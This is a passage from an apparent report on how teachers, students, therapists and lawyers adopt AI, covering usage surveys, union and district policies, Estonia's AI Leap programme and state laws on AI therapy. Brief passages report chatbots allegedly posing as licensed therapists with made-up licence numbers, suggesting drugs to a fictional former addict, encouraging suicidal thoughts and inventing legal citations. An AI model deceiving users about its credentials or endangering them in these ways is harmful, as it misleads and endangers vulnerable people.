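Richard Carlson found much faster change in *Adoption of Educational Innovations* (1965). He interviewed the superintendents (chief administrators) of 38 school districts around Pittsburgh about modern mathematics, a curriculum that taught ideas such as sets to young children. One superintendent had adopted it in 1958, and the total reached 5 in 1959, 15 in 1960, 27 in 1961, 35 in 1962 and all 38 in 1963. Going from 10% to 90% adoption took about three years. The first adopter had few friends among the others. Adoption rose quickly after six superintendents,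 who were friends and respected by the rest, took it up.

Carlson's account has the same weakness as the original story about tetracycline in Illinois, because all 38 superintendents were hearing about modern mathematics at the same time, from publishers and from a national campaign that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. Carlson also dated adoption by the superintendent's decision rather than by what teachers did in class. Many districts had returned to traditional arithmetic by the late 1970s.

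In *Teachers and Machines* (1986), Larry Cuban, a historian of education and former superintendent, used old surveys and school records to trace the classroom use of film, radio, television and the first school computers. Each time, enthusiasts promised a revolution and administrators bought equipment, but most teachers used it only occasionally. Cuban and two colleagues later studied two Silicon Valley high schools where computers were plentiful. Of the 21 teachers they interviewed, 13 believed computers had changed their teaching, but only four had changed it in a major way.

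Two schools are a very small sample, though low use is more striking in schools with so much equipment. Cuban's explanation was that a teacher has to keep 30 children busy and cover a syllabus, and a textbook does that more reliably than a projector she has to book. AI avoids much of this difficulty because she can use it alone at home to write the next day's worksheet.

### Teachers' own use of AI

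RAND, an American research organisation, has surveyed teachers about their use of AI since 2023. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) reports the first survey, and *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* (Kaufman, Woo and colleagues) covers the rest of the 2023–24 school year. RAND's 2025 results come from an eSchool News article, *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* The table also includes a Gallup survey and one by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, as reported in Education Week (2025).

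| Period | Survey | What counts as use | Share of teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | RAND, all subjects | Using AI for teaching | 18% |
| School year 2023–24 | RAND, English, maths and science | Used AI for planning or teaching that year | 25% |
| School year 2024–25 | RAND, core subjects | Using AI for instruction | 53% |
| Spring 2025 | Gallup, all subjects | Used AI for any of nine work tasks | 60% |
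| School year 2024–25 | Center for Democracy and Technology | Used AI | 85% |

The three figures for 2024–25 range from 53% to 85%, so the choice of survey affects the result as much as a year or two of growth does. Gallup recruited its teachers from RAND's panel, which suggests that the gap between 53% and 60% comes mostly from the question. Gallup asked about nine tasks and counted teachers as AI users if they used it for any one of them. About half of these users, or 32% of all teachers, used AI at least weekly.

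According to Education Week (2024), the 18% counts only teachers who used AI regularly, and another 15% had tried it. Together they make 33%, more than the 25% that RAND found the next spring. RAND's definition of AI was also broad, and included adaptive learning software and virtual assistants as well as chatbots. Kaufman and colleagues warn against comparing their 25% directly with the 18%, because the surveys covered different groups of teachers.

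The rise from 25% to 53% is the safest basis for estimating speed, since both figures describe teachers of the main subjects. It implies a 10–90 time of about 3.6 years on a logistic curve that ends at 100%, or about three years on one that ends at 80%. These estimates are rough, but teachers seem to be adopting AI about as fast as Carlson's superintendents adopted modern mathematics, and more slowly than doctors took up OpenEvidence.

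Gallup's 2026 report on teachers repeats that six in ten use AI, but that figure comes from earlier research, so it doesn't show that use has levelled off.

Much of this use leaves lessons looking as they did before. Most of the AI users in the 2023–24 survey used it to plan, and only 36% had introduced it to their pupils, which is about 9% of all the teachers surveyed. In Walton Family Foundation and Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), weekly users estimated that they save 5.9 hours a week. Saving time on worksheets gives teachers a reason to keep using AI but no particular reason to teach differently. Wide adoption of AI is therefore compatible with Cuban's finding that machines changed teaching little.

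Some teachers refuse AI on principle. In a survey described in the University of Illinois' *How are Illinois Teachers Using AI?*, 32% of teachers never used AI in the classroom, and 44% of those gave as a reason that it should not be used in education. That is about one in seven of the teachers surveyed, but the true share could be well above or below that because the survey did not weight its answers to match the state's teachers. Of all the teachers surveyed, 90%, including many who used AI in the classroom, were concerned that it may reduce pupils' critical thinking.

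### Homework

Students have taken up AI without waiting for their teachers. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports results from RAND's American Youth Panel, which asked middle school, high school and college students whether they used AI for homework. The share who did rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow*. Middle and high school students accounted for most of the rise. The panel had more than 1,000 respondents, so a 14-point increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

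Over the same seven months, the share of students who thought AI harmed critical thinking rose from 54% to 67%. Even among students who used AI, 60% thought so. This worry evidently does little to stop use, so polls showing concern among parents or teachers may not predict slower adoption.

Teachers had little part in introducing students to AI. In RAND's 2025 survey, more than 80% of students said their teachers had not explicitly taught them how to use AI for schoolwork. Students worked out their own rules. About 45% considered it cheating to get direct answers from AI, but nearly 80% thought it was not cheating to use it to understand an assignment. Half of the students in the survey worried about being falsely accused of cheating. If teachers suspect students of using AI and students are afraid to mention it, they are unlikely to have a useful conversation about which tools work well.

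Pupils can bypass a teacher more easily than patients can bypass a prescriber, because they can use a chatbot on a phone to write an essay without anyone's approval. The school still sets and marks the work, so a teacher can make AI less useful by having pupils write essays by hand in class. RAND's question about homework would not measure that kind of resistance.

### When schools neither approve nor forbid

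*Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, describes a Gallup survey of 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026. The survey asked what guidance administrators had given them on using AI for ten tasks. Only 18% had any formal guidance, such as a written policy. Another 48% had only informal guidance, such as a conversation or a shared understanding, and 34% had none.

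Schools have probably written more rules than this suggests. In RAND's 2025 survey, 45% of principals said their school or district had a policy on AI. That figure would include policies that ban pupils from cheating with chatbots but don't cover whether teachers may use AI to mark essays. Some teachers may also be unaware of a policy that exists.

Very few schools discourage teachers from using AI. Guidance was most often negative about marking, but only 10% of the teachers who had guidance on that task said it discouraged them from using AI. Since 58% had no guidance on marking, about 4% of all teachers had been discouraged from using AI for it. Guidance was more favourable for work that pupils never see. Among teachers with guidance on adapting materials for individual pupils, 58% said it encouraged AI, compared with 35% for tutoring.

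Formal guidance was more likely than informal guidance to encourage AI use. For making pupil materials, 69% of teachers with formal guidance said it encouraged AI, compared with 51% of those with informal guidance. Fewer than one teacher in ten had formal guidance on any given task, so the 69% is based on about 200 answers at most. The difference is probably real, but it does not show that writing a policy makes a school keener on AI, because administrators who like AI may be quicker to write one. The survey also measured what the guidance encouraged, not whether teachers then used AI more.

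At least half of teachers were using AI by 2025, so silence from administrators did not prevent it from spreading. But the silence left each teacher to judge whether a tool was accurate and whether she could safely put a pupil's work into it. Cautious teachers hold back in these conditions, even as more confident ones go ahead. Ray Yanek, an English teacher in Illinois, told Education Week (2026) that the lack of guidance keeps some teachers from experimenting because they do not know what is acceptable. Nobody seems to have measured how many teachers hold back for this reason.

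The lack of guidance also widens differences between schools. In 2023–24, 25% of principals in the lowest-poverty schools reported that their school or district had provided guidance on AI, compared with 13% in the highest-poverty schools. Teachers in the lowest-poverty schools were also more likely to use AI. Mort found that richer districts changed first, and they seem to be adopting AI first too, although its most popular tools have free versions.

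A forecaster could easily mistake this silence for permission. Members of a profession that has approved a tool have some reason to defend it, because they have committed themselves to it. If nobody has made a decision, a school board can quickly reverse the position with little organised opposition.

### Parents and the officials who buy the software

In a 2025 RAND survey, school district leaders were much less worried than parents that greater use of AI could harm students' critical thinking.

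| Group | Believe that more AI use could harm critical thinking |
|---|---|
| Parents | 61% |
| High school students | 55% |
| Middle school students | 48% |
| District leaders | 22% |

The 39-point gap between parents and district leaders is too large for sampling error to explain. District leaders may know more about the software, or they may be thinking of different uses. In RAND's interviews in the winter of 2023–24, district leaders said they focused more on getting teachers to use AI than on rules for students, because they saw that AI could make teachers' jobs easier. Parents are more likely to picture a child copying an answer.

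Teachers' concerns about AI seem closer to those of parents than to those of their own managers. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey, 47% of teachers and half of parents were concerned that AI weakens pupils' connections with one another. The Illinois teachers' worry about critical thinking also suggests this, though the wording of that question differed from RAND's.

These surveys measure parents' fears, which are an imperfect guide to whom they trust. In Ipsos' international polling, people trust teachers far more than AI chatbots, so a parent who hears conflicting advice from the two will probably lean towards the teacher. That trust makes little difference if the teacher has no advice to give. Parents who campaigned against AI in 2026 mainly opposed software that children use directly, and the restrictions they won still let teachers plan lessons with AI. This suggests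 that many parents accept teachers using AI, but campaigners are not a random sample of parents.

### Unions that take the money and ask for limits

American teachers' unions have helped AI companies reach teachers while trying to keep some of their products away from children. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has 1.8 million members, and its New York City branch founded the National Academy for AI Instruction with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy offers free training to all AFT members, according to Education International's *United States* (2025). K-12 Dive reported that the academy has $23 million over five years and aims to train more than 400,000 teachers by 2030. That is less than $60 per teacher, enough for a short course but not much classroom practice.

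The companies' money raises the same doubt as Wallace's promotion of hybrid corn, in which he had a financial stake. The AFT and the National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, both tried to limit the conflict of interest in their training deals. According to The Independent, educators design and lead the courses, which include tools from several companies, and the unions own the materials. Even a neutral course will lead teachers to use AI when they might not have otherwise, which benefits all the companies involved.

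Less than a year later, in a speech on 27 May 2026, AFT president Randi Weingarten called for a ban on companion chatbots for anyone under 16 and an end to AI tools that elementary school pupils use directly. The AFT's *Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On* also proposes a tax on large technology companies and research on AI funded from outside the industry. Older pupils could use AI under a teacher's supervision. Weingarten said she was "not calling for a total ban on AI".

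She also expected AI to come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" that year, according to *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026). The union in St. Paul, Minnesota, already had AI language in its contract. Bargaining may give teachers some of the control over AI that licensing law gives doctors, although a contract binds only one district and expires.

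In September the AFT and Microsoft agreed on a privacy and safety standard for schools. Among other things, it bars the company from training AI on students' data and requires human oversight of AI decisions. The agreement is a 30-page memorandum, Education Week reported, but districts can copy its protections into their own contracts with Microsoft. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* gives every American district this option from 1 November 2026. Anthropic signed a binding agreement on 9 November. AFT (2026) said this agreement would make such standards enforceable in thousands of schools.

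A union that secures these protections may speed up purchases, because a cautious district no longer has to negotiate them itself. The agreements are too recent for anyone to have measured whether this happens.

Other teachers' groups want to go further than the AFT. The Massachusetts Teachers Association, a union of 117,000 educators, calls in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026) for keeping AI out of public education until people fully understand its risks. The toolkit gives members draft resolutions for school committees to pass and contract language to bargain for. A December opinion article in CalMatters, *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026), called for a statewide moratorium until teachers have had training and privacy laws are stronger.

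These positions are hard to reconcile with surveys in which most teachers say they use AI. Union activists may differ from the members who answer surveys, or teachers may see their own use of AI as separate from their students' use. The AFT's programme fits the second explanation quite well, because it trains teachers to use AI and restricts what young children may use.

### New York and Los Angeles

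The two largest American school districts restricted pupils' use of AI on the same day, 2 September 2026. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade (about age 13). The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's enrolment. Up to 50,000 high school students may join five supervised pilots, one of which limits them to 15 minutes a week with a reading tool. Teachers may still use approved AI to plan lessons, and there are exceptions for pupils with disabilities and those learning English.

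Los Angeles went further and barred all students from using AI tools for the 2026–27 school year. Previously, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after a course in responsible use, according to K-12 Dive. Education Week reported that the decision surprised school board members, who heard about it from district officials at a committee meeting. New York's change was also abrupt, coming less than six months after New York City Public Schools (2026) issued guidance on AI for teachers and school leaders.

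The AFT pointed out that both cities had adopted a framework similar to its own. Its speech came first, but both policies went further than it had proposed. Weingarten had asked to remove AI only from elementary schools; New York's moratorium also covers middle schools, and Los Angeles's covers everyone. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) traces both policies to parents' concern about technology in schools. The main campaigners in Los Angeles were Schools Beyond Screens, a group of parents and teachers that had already won limits on screen time in June. Parents were probably the stronger force, with unions supplying a ready-made policy and some respectability. The timing doesn't show which mattered more, because both were campaigning in the same months.

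The restrictions may spread. Candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). The Trump administration, by contrast, has urged companies to pay for AI education, though its education department said in August that limits on devices are a local decision.

The bans can achieve less than the headlines suggest. Klein reports that removing AI from schools is technically very difficult because so many ordinary digital tools now include it. Los Angeles blocks it on district devices, but a student with a phone can still use a chatbot for homework. A survey of school software might therefore show almost no AI use while RAND's figure for homework use kept rising.

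Banning classroom AI tutors may also reduce their use by less than it appears to. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* describes two randomised trials in which 40% to 47% of students never opened the AI platform they had been given, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. The same review found the strongest results where AI supported human tutors. There is little evidence on whether students gain or lose from AI. K-12 Dive reported that Stanford researchers reviewed more than 1,100 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 that evaluated its effects on students or teachers.

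New York has promised a report on its moratorium and pilots. The report would be most useful if it compared pupils' use of AI at home with that in a similar city that had no ban. Without this comparison, the city will know little beyond what happened on its own computers.

### Estonia's central programme

Estonia made the opposite decision. Its AI Leap programme, a partnership between the government and private companies, began in upper secondary schools in the 2025–26 school year. It gives students free access to ChatGPT (Shah, 2026, *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*) and trains their teachers. Because central government set one starting date for the whole country, the programme avoided the years of lag between districts that Mort measured.

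Schools in the programme still differed. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper, describes visits to five upper secondary schools between February and April 2026. The writer, who took part in the programme's student scheme and had begun as a sceptic, interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers. The gap between schools surprised the writer most. In some, people did not know how to create an account or change a password. Five schools can't represent a country, but the pattern is the one Cuban described, in which every school gets the equipment and its use depends on the teachers.

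Like the unions, the students were not eager to replace their teachers with AI. The programme and two youth organisations held discussions with 950 students in 18 schools that spring. Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026) reports that the students most often said that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates, and that they also wanted clear rules. They may have been polite to their hosts, but politeness to an AI programme is unlikely to have led them to praise teachers.

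The University of Tartu's ethics centre assessed the programme's risks at the request of the foundation that runs it. Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026) lists 12 risks, including those to the teacher's role, the reliability of assessment and the Estonian language. According to the analysis, AI can strengthen education only if educational aims direct its use. AI Leap notes that the risk scenarios are not predictions. Neither the risk analysis nor the interviews compare students in the programme with similar students outside it, so they cannot show whether the programme improved learning.

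Schools seem to want the programme. Ivo Visak, who runs it, said in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) that every vocational school he knew of had asked to join, and the programme is extending to them in 2026–27. Other countries may struggle to copy it. Emanuele Bardone, a researcher at the University of Tartu, discussed the reasons in *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?*, an episode of the podcast Education Technology Society. Estonia also has only about 1.3 million people, so a ministry there can reach every upper secondary school in a way that the US federal government cannot.

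Visak also said that younger pupils, whom the programme does not yet cover, were already using AI on a massive scale. Estonia had not given them accounts, and New York has now banned AI at school for children of the same age. In both places, a child with a phone can still use a chatbot outside school. The authorities' choice probably has more effect on whether a teacher is involved than on whether the child uses AI.

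## Therapists and lawyers: licensing rules and clients who use chatbots

American states generally bar people without a licence from selling therapy or legal services. But these laws restrict the people who offer a service, so someone who asks ChatGPT at home about a panic attack or an eviction notice breaks no rule. The company behind the chatbot can reply that it never offered therapy or legal advice. Licensing could therefore keep AI companies out of the paid market while clients use chatbots for free instead of going to a therapist or lawyer.

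### What Illinois banned

Illinois has one of the strictest laws on AI in therapy. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health.

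The Act also limits therapists' own use of AI. They may use it for billing, appointments, session notes and finding outside services for a client if they take full responsibility for the results. If a therapist records or transcribes a session, the client must first agree in writing to the use of AI, and accepting a company's general terms of use does not count. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. AI may not detect a client's emotions or hold a therapeutic conversation with the client.

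The Act's ban on therapeutic conversation is broad because the definition includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. A therapist whose chatbot sent a client a comforting message between sessions would probably break the law. The table applies the Act to some ordinary situations.

| Situation in Illinois | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A therapist's software writes notes from a recorded session | Legal if the client consents in writing |
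| A therapist's chatbot counsels clients between sessions | Banned |
| A company advertises an AI therapist | Banned |
| A relaxation app makes no claim to offer therapy | Legal, as self-help material |
| A resident asks a general chatbot about her depression | Legal for her, unclear for the company |

The last row probably describes the most common of these situations. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that the Act could be hard to enforce because companies might be able to comply by adding a disclaimer to their websites. Mario Treto, who heads the department that enforces the Act, said only that he would look at "the letter of the law".

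The department can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation, and it acts on complaints. Complaints are a poor way to police private conversations, because the person who knows what the chatbot wrote is the user, who chose it and may like it. No fine under the Act seems to have become public, but the law has had some effect. Ash Therapy, an AI therapy service, blocked users in Illinois while it waited to learn how to comply, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*.

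States can also use older laws against chatbots that pose as professionals. The Consumer Federation of America led a complaint to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states about characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The complaint alleged that some characters claimed to be licensed therapists and gave made-up licence numbers. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over its psychiatrist characters, accusing it of practising medicine without a licence (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*).

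### Who wanted the ban

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) worked on the law with legislators and the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, and both chambers passed it unanimously. IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) presents the law as protecting patients and "protecting the jobs" of the state's therapists.

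Legislators had safety to consider as well as jobs. The department's announcement cites a news report of a therapy chatbot that suggested methamphetamine to a fictional former addict. A mother who sued over her teenage son's suicide alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had falsely claimed to be a licensed therapist. Because professional interest and safety concerns favored the same outcome, the Illinois vote can't show how much the social workers' support mattered.

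California is a better test of therapists' influence because other powerful groups opposed them. Associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers sponsored a similar bill, SB 903, together with a health workers' union. The state's medical and hospital associations opposed it, as did technology companies and the chamber of commerce (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 903 (Padilla)*, 2026). The state board that licenses many of California's therapists wanted changes before giving full support (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026).

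The bill was somewhat looser than the Illinois Act because it let a chatbot talk to patients if the FDA had approved it for that purpose. Legislators passed it by 40–0 and 74–1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). Therapists supported the bill, and doctors' organisations were among its opponents.

Laws elsewhere differ in what they forbid. The table draws on Moen (2026), *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by a maker of a mental health app.

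| State | Main rule | In force | Largest fine per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users type | May 2025 | $2,500 |
| Nevada | Companies may not present AI as a therapist or doctor, or build it to provide professional mental health care | July 2025 | $15,000 |
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy | August 2025 | $10,000 |
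| Tennessee | Companies may not advertise AI as a mental health professional | July 2026 | $5,000 |

Rhode Island copied the structure of Illinois's law almost word for word in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version that month. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado and Maine. It leaves out Utah, which allows such chatbots with conditions, as it did prescription renewals without a doctor's signature. A count of "states that ban AI therapy" is a poor basis for a forecast, because Tennessee's law restricts only advertising and claims, while Illinois's also covers the service itself.

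Many more rules may follow. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures. Moen found twelve laws in eleven states on companion chatbots, which generally require a notice that the user is talking to AI and a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services. Those laws apply to conversations that nobody calls therapy, so they may reach more of the people who confide in chatbots.

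### Why people confide in chatbots

The California committee's analysis cites a July 2025 study by Rousmaniere and colleagues, in which nearly half of respondents with mental health challenges had used a chatbot for psychological support. Most of them found it helpful. If a quarter of American adults have such challenges, about one adult in eight would have used a chatbot this way. The true share may well be lower, since people who already use AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. A single conversation is also very different from weekly sessions.

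The committee also cites research from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, in which nearly half of American adults with mental health needs reported barriers to care, including cost, stigma and a shortage of services. A chatbot removes much of the cost and stigma and is available at any hour. Many chatbot users might therefore not have been seeing a therapist before they started using one.

Studies of purpose-built therapy chatbots have found small to moderate improvements, roughly half the size of those from conventional cognitive behavioural therapy, mostly among people with mild or moderate difficulties. In a trial with 70 college students, those who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks became less depressed and anxious. Woebot gave scripted replies, so the result is weak evidence about general chatbots, which compose their own. People in severe distress are at greater risk, and the lawsuits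 over teenagers' deaths allege that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Woebot's consumer app had served about 1.5 million people when it closed in 2025. The committee attributes the closure to difficulty with the FDA's marketing rules and to competition from general chatbots such as ChatGPT. This is the clearest example in therapy of regulation favouring a less regulated product. Woebot had to seek authorisation because it set out to offer treatment, while companies whose chatbots people used for the same purpose did not, because they made no medical claim. But competition might have closed Woebot anyway, and the closure was reported a month before Illinois acted.

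The Illinois law could have a similar effect on therapists. Wysa, another therapy chatbot, offers exercises between therapy appointments. One study found that people who used its tools between sessions were three times more likely to complete their therapy, though more motivated patients may also be more likely to use an app. An Illinois therapist who gave clients a chatbot like this would risk a fine, but the same clients could still talk to ChatGPT without telling her. The ban therefore restricts chatbot use most when a therapist is involved and might notice a problem.

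### What lawyers' rules cover

Every American state reserves the practice of law for licensed lawyers. The rules vary, but they usually let anyone publish general legal information and bar unlicensed people from advising a client on a particular case. AI that gives legal advice without a lawyer's supervision may break these unauthorised-practice rules in many places, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A chatbot that explains eviction law in general looks like a published guide, but it looks much more like a lawyer when it reads a tenant's lease and drafts her defence. As with therapy, the rules restrict whoever provides the advice, and people have long been free to represent themselves in most cases with whatever help they can find.

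In July 2024 the American Bar Association, the largest association of American lawyers, applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers must understand what a tool can and cannot do and check its output, with more checking for riskier work, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains. They must also protect clients' confidences, which restricts what they can type into a commercial chatbot.

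Courts were already punishing lawyers who did not check AI output. In the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge sanctioned lawyers who had filed citations invented by a chatbot. Some federal courts then began to require lawyers to disclose their use of AI and certify that they had verified the results, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Unknowingly filing an invented case is mainly a failure of competence. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that it becomes dishonesty towards the court when the lawyer learns that the case is false and still relies on it.

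The duty to check also affects how much a lawyer gains from AI. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a trial in which experienced public defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, and 66% of the answers had problems. Suppose a question takes 30 minutes to research by hand and 10 minutes to check when AI answers it. If 66% of answers fail and the lawyer has to start again, the average time is

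10 + 0.66 × 30 ≈ 30 minutes

and AI saves nothing. If only one answer in five fails, the average falls to 16 minutes. A flawed answer may still be a useful start, so the first figure is too gloomy, and newer models probably make fewer errors. As errors become rarer, the same duty to check costs less, so lawyers' use could rise sharply with no change in the rules.

### How many lawyers use AI

Surveys of lawyers give different results even for the same year. National Jurist's *Is AI a tool or threat for law?* gives figures from the ABA's 2025 Legal Industry Report. The other figures come from the legal news service Law360, in *What Attorneys Really Think Of AI* (2025) and *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026). The last column assumes a logistic curve that levels off at 100%.

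| Survey and measure | Earlier share | Later share | Implied 10–90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA: personally used generative AI for work | 27% (2024) | 31% (2025) | 23 years |
| Law360: used generative AI for at least one purpose | 35% (2024) | 54% (2025) | 5.6 years |
| Law360: law firm lawyers using AI three or more times a week | 27% (2025) | 47% (2026) | 5.0 years |

The ABA's four-point rise is small enough to be mostly noise, so the 23 years means little, although taken alone the figures suggest that lawyers were adopting AI more slowly than farmers anywhere adopted hybrid corn. Law360's figures may overstate adoption, because lawyers who answer a survey about AI probably use it more than most, and Law360's owner, LexisNexis, sells AI research tools. Still, Law360 found rapid growth two years running, and by 2026, 70% of its law firm respondents used AI at least weekly, close to the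 share of American doctors who had brought AI into their practice.

Firm size also affects adoption. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details used AI tools built for legal work in 2025. In the ABA report, only 21% of respondents said their firm had formally adopted generative AI. Since 31% used it themselves, at least three in ten of the users did so without their firm having formally adopted it, much as some hospital doctors used OpenEvidence without their employer's approval.

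In *Attorneys and AI*, Hall, Turner and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 American legal professionals about how they were making sense of AI. According to a summary by Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation*, the lawyers judged AI largely by their duties of competence, confidentiality and candour, and by what it might do to legal institutions. Interviews with 44 people can't show how common a view is, but they do suggest that professional rules influence which tasks lawyers give to AI. A survey that asked only whether lawyers use AI would miss this effect.

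Lawyers for poorer clients have reason to want help because they have so many cases. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) describes a field study in which legal aid staff had access to generative AI for a month. Afterwards, 90% said it had made them more productive, and 75% intended to keep using it. Public defenders in another study were much warier, and 85% of those interviewed doubted that AI could reliably verify its own research. Both results can be true, since a tool can speed up letters and summaries but still be unsafe for citations.

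### Clients without a professional

New York's court rule on AI applies to everyone who files papers, including people representing themselves. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have reviewed it and made sure it contains no invented cases, and the court may impose sanctions if it does. A lawyer can look up a doubtful case in a subscription database, but a tenant defending herself may not know where to look and would most likely ask the chatbot that invented the case.

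The rule shows that the courts expect such filings, but it doesn't show how many there are. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* notes that little is known about why people use generative AI in legal disputes or whether they expect it to become a habit. Its title suggests that some people hope a letter in legal language will frighten a landlord or former employer into settling. Such disputes often end before anyone files anything, so they wouldn't appear in court records.

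People who consult a chatbot instead of a lawyer may also lose legal protection for what they disclose. Attorney–client privilege generally lets people keep confidential conversations with their lawyers out of court. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* warns that case details typed into a commercial AI service may fall outside the privilege, so a court could order their disclosure. The warning was for public defenders, but someone without a lawyer has an even weaker claim to privilege. If a tenant asks a chatbot whether it matters that she stopped paying rent in March, her landlord may be able to use the message as evidence.

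Confidentiality is also a problem when clients use chatbots for therapy. The Illinois Act makes conversations with a licensed therapist confidential, with limited exceptions. The Consumer Federation of America alleged that therapist characters on chatbot platforms had falsely promised the same protection. When Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect users' private conversations in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that adult users' data would be included. A therapist's files, by contrast, remain subject to confidentiality law even if her practice closes.

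### How professions redraw their work

A profession can respond to AI by adopting it as well as by banning a competitor. In *How Professionals Adapt to Artificial Intelligence*, Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring (2023) studied accountants and lawyers in England between 2018 and 2020, at medium-sized firms with revenues of £25 million to £250 million and corporate clients. These firms were adopting software such as Kira, which searches contracts, and InFlo, which analyses accounting data. Both did work that junior professionals had done by hand.

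Faulconbridge and colleagues studied what sociologists call boundary work, meaning efforts to change or defend the line between one group's work and another's. Professionals may compete by arguing that only they can interpret an ambiguous contract. They may also collaborate with outsiders, or reorganise so that different groups can work together. Earlier studies had usually examined one of these responses at a time, but the researchers found that the responses depend on one another.

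Suppose a law firm buys software to search a client's contracts. Its lawyers insist that only they can judge what an unusual clause means, but they need data specialists to run the software, so they have to share other parts of the work with those specialists to defend their own role. Faulconbridge and colleagues call this forced step a "necessity tie". The firm can now read all of the client's contracts instead of a sample, and can sell warnings about future problems as a new service, which the researchers call an "opportunity tie". The service gives the lawyers more to interpret, which strengthens their claim that only they can do it.

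The researchers concluded that AI was changing the professions' work without ending it, and that lawyers and accountants had responded in much the same way. The similarity surprised them and makes the finding more convincing. But the study ended before ChatGPT was released, when clients had no comparable tool. Corporate clients also need somebody to take responsibility for advice on a large deal. A person who wants a letter to her landlord may care much less about that, so the finding probably applies better to commercial law than to everyday disputes.

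The Illinois Act draws a similar line by statute, allowing software to handle notes and billing but reserving conversation for the therapist. Therapists have less scope than law firms to sell something new in return, because the conversation is the service. That may help explain why therapists turned to legislators, while lawyers, who already had unauthorised-practice rules, have been adopting the tools.

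### Slower adoption or adoption elsewhere

People often claim that licensing rules slow the adoption of AI and push it into unlicensed channels. There is some evidence that they slow the adoption of AI sold as therapy. Ash Therapy left Illinois and has no obvious way to return without licensed staff. But one company leaving one state does not show that fewer people there use AI for support. There is no sign that the Illinois law has slowed therapists' own use of AI for paperwork, which it allows. In an American Psychiatric Association survey, over a quarter of members used AI to help with notes.

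Many people use chatbots without going through a therapist, but the evidence leaves open whether licensing is the reason. Rousmaniere's study came out before the Illinois law took effect, so the law can't have caused the chatbot use it found. Licensing in general may have contributed, since long training limits the number of therapists and helps keep prices high, but insurance and stigma matter too. AI use also hasn't moved to an unlicensed channel if the users would otherwise have had no help.

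A survey could test the effect of the Illinois law by comparing chatbot use there with use in neighbouring states that have no such law. If 12% of adults in one state and 15% in another used chatbots for support, researchers would need about 2,000 respondents in each state to detect the difference reliably. They would also need figures from before August 2025, because the states may already have differed.

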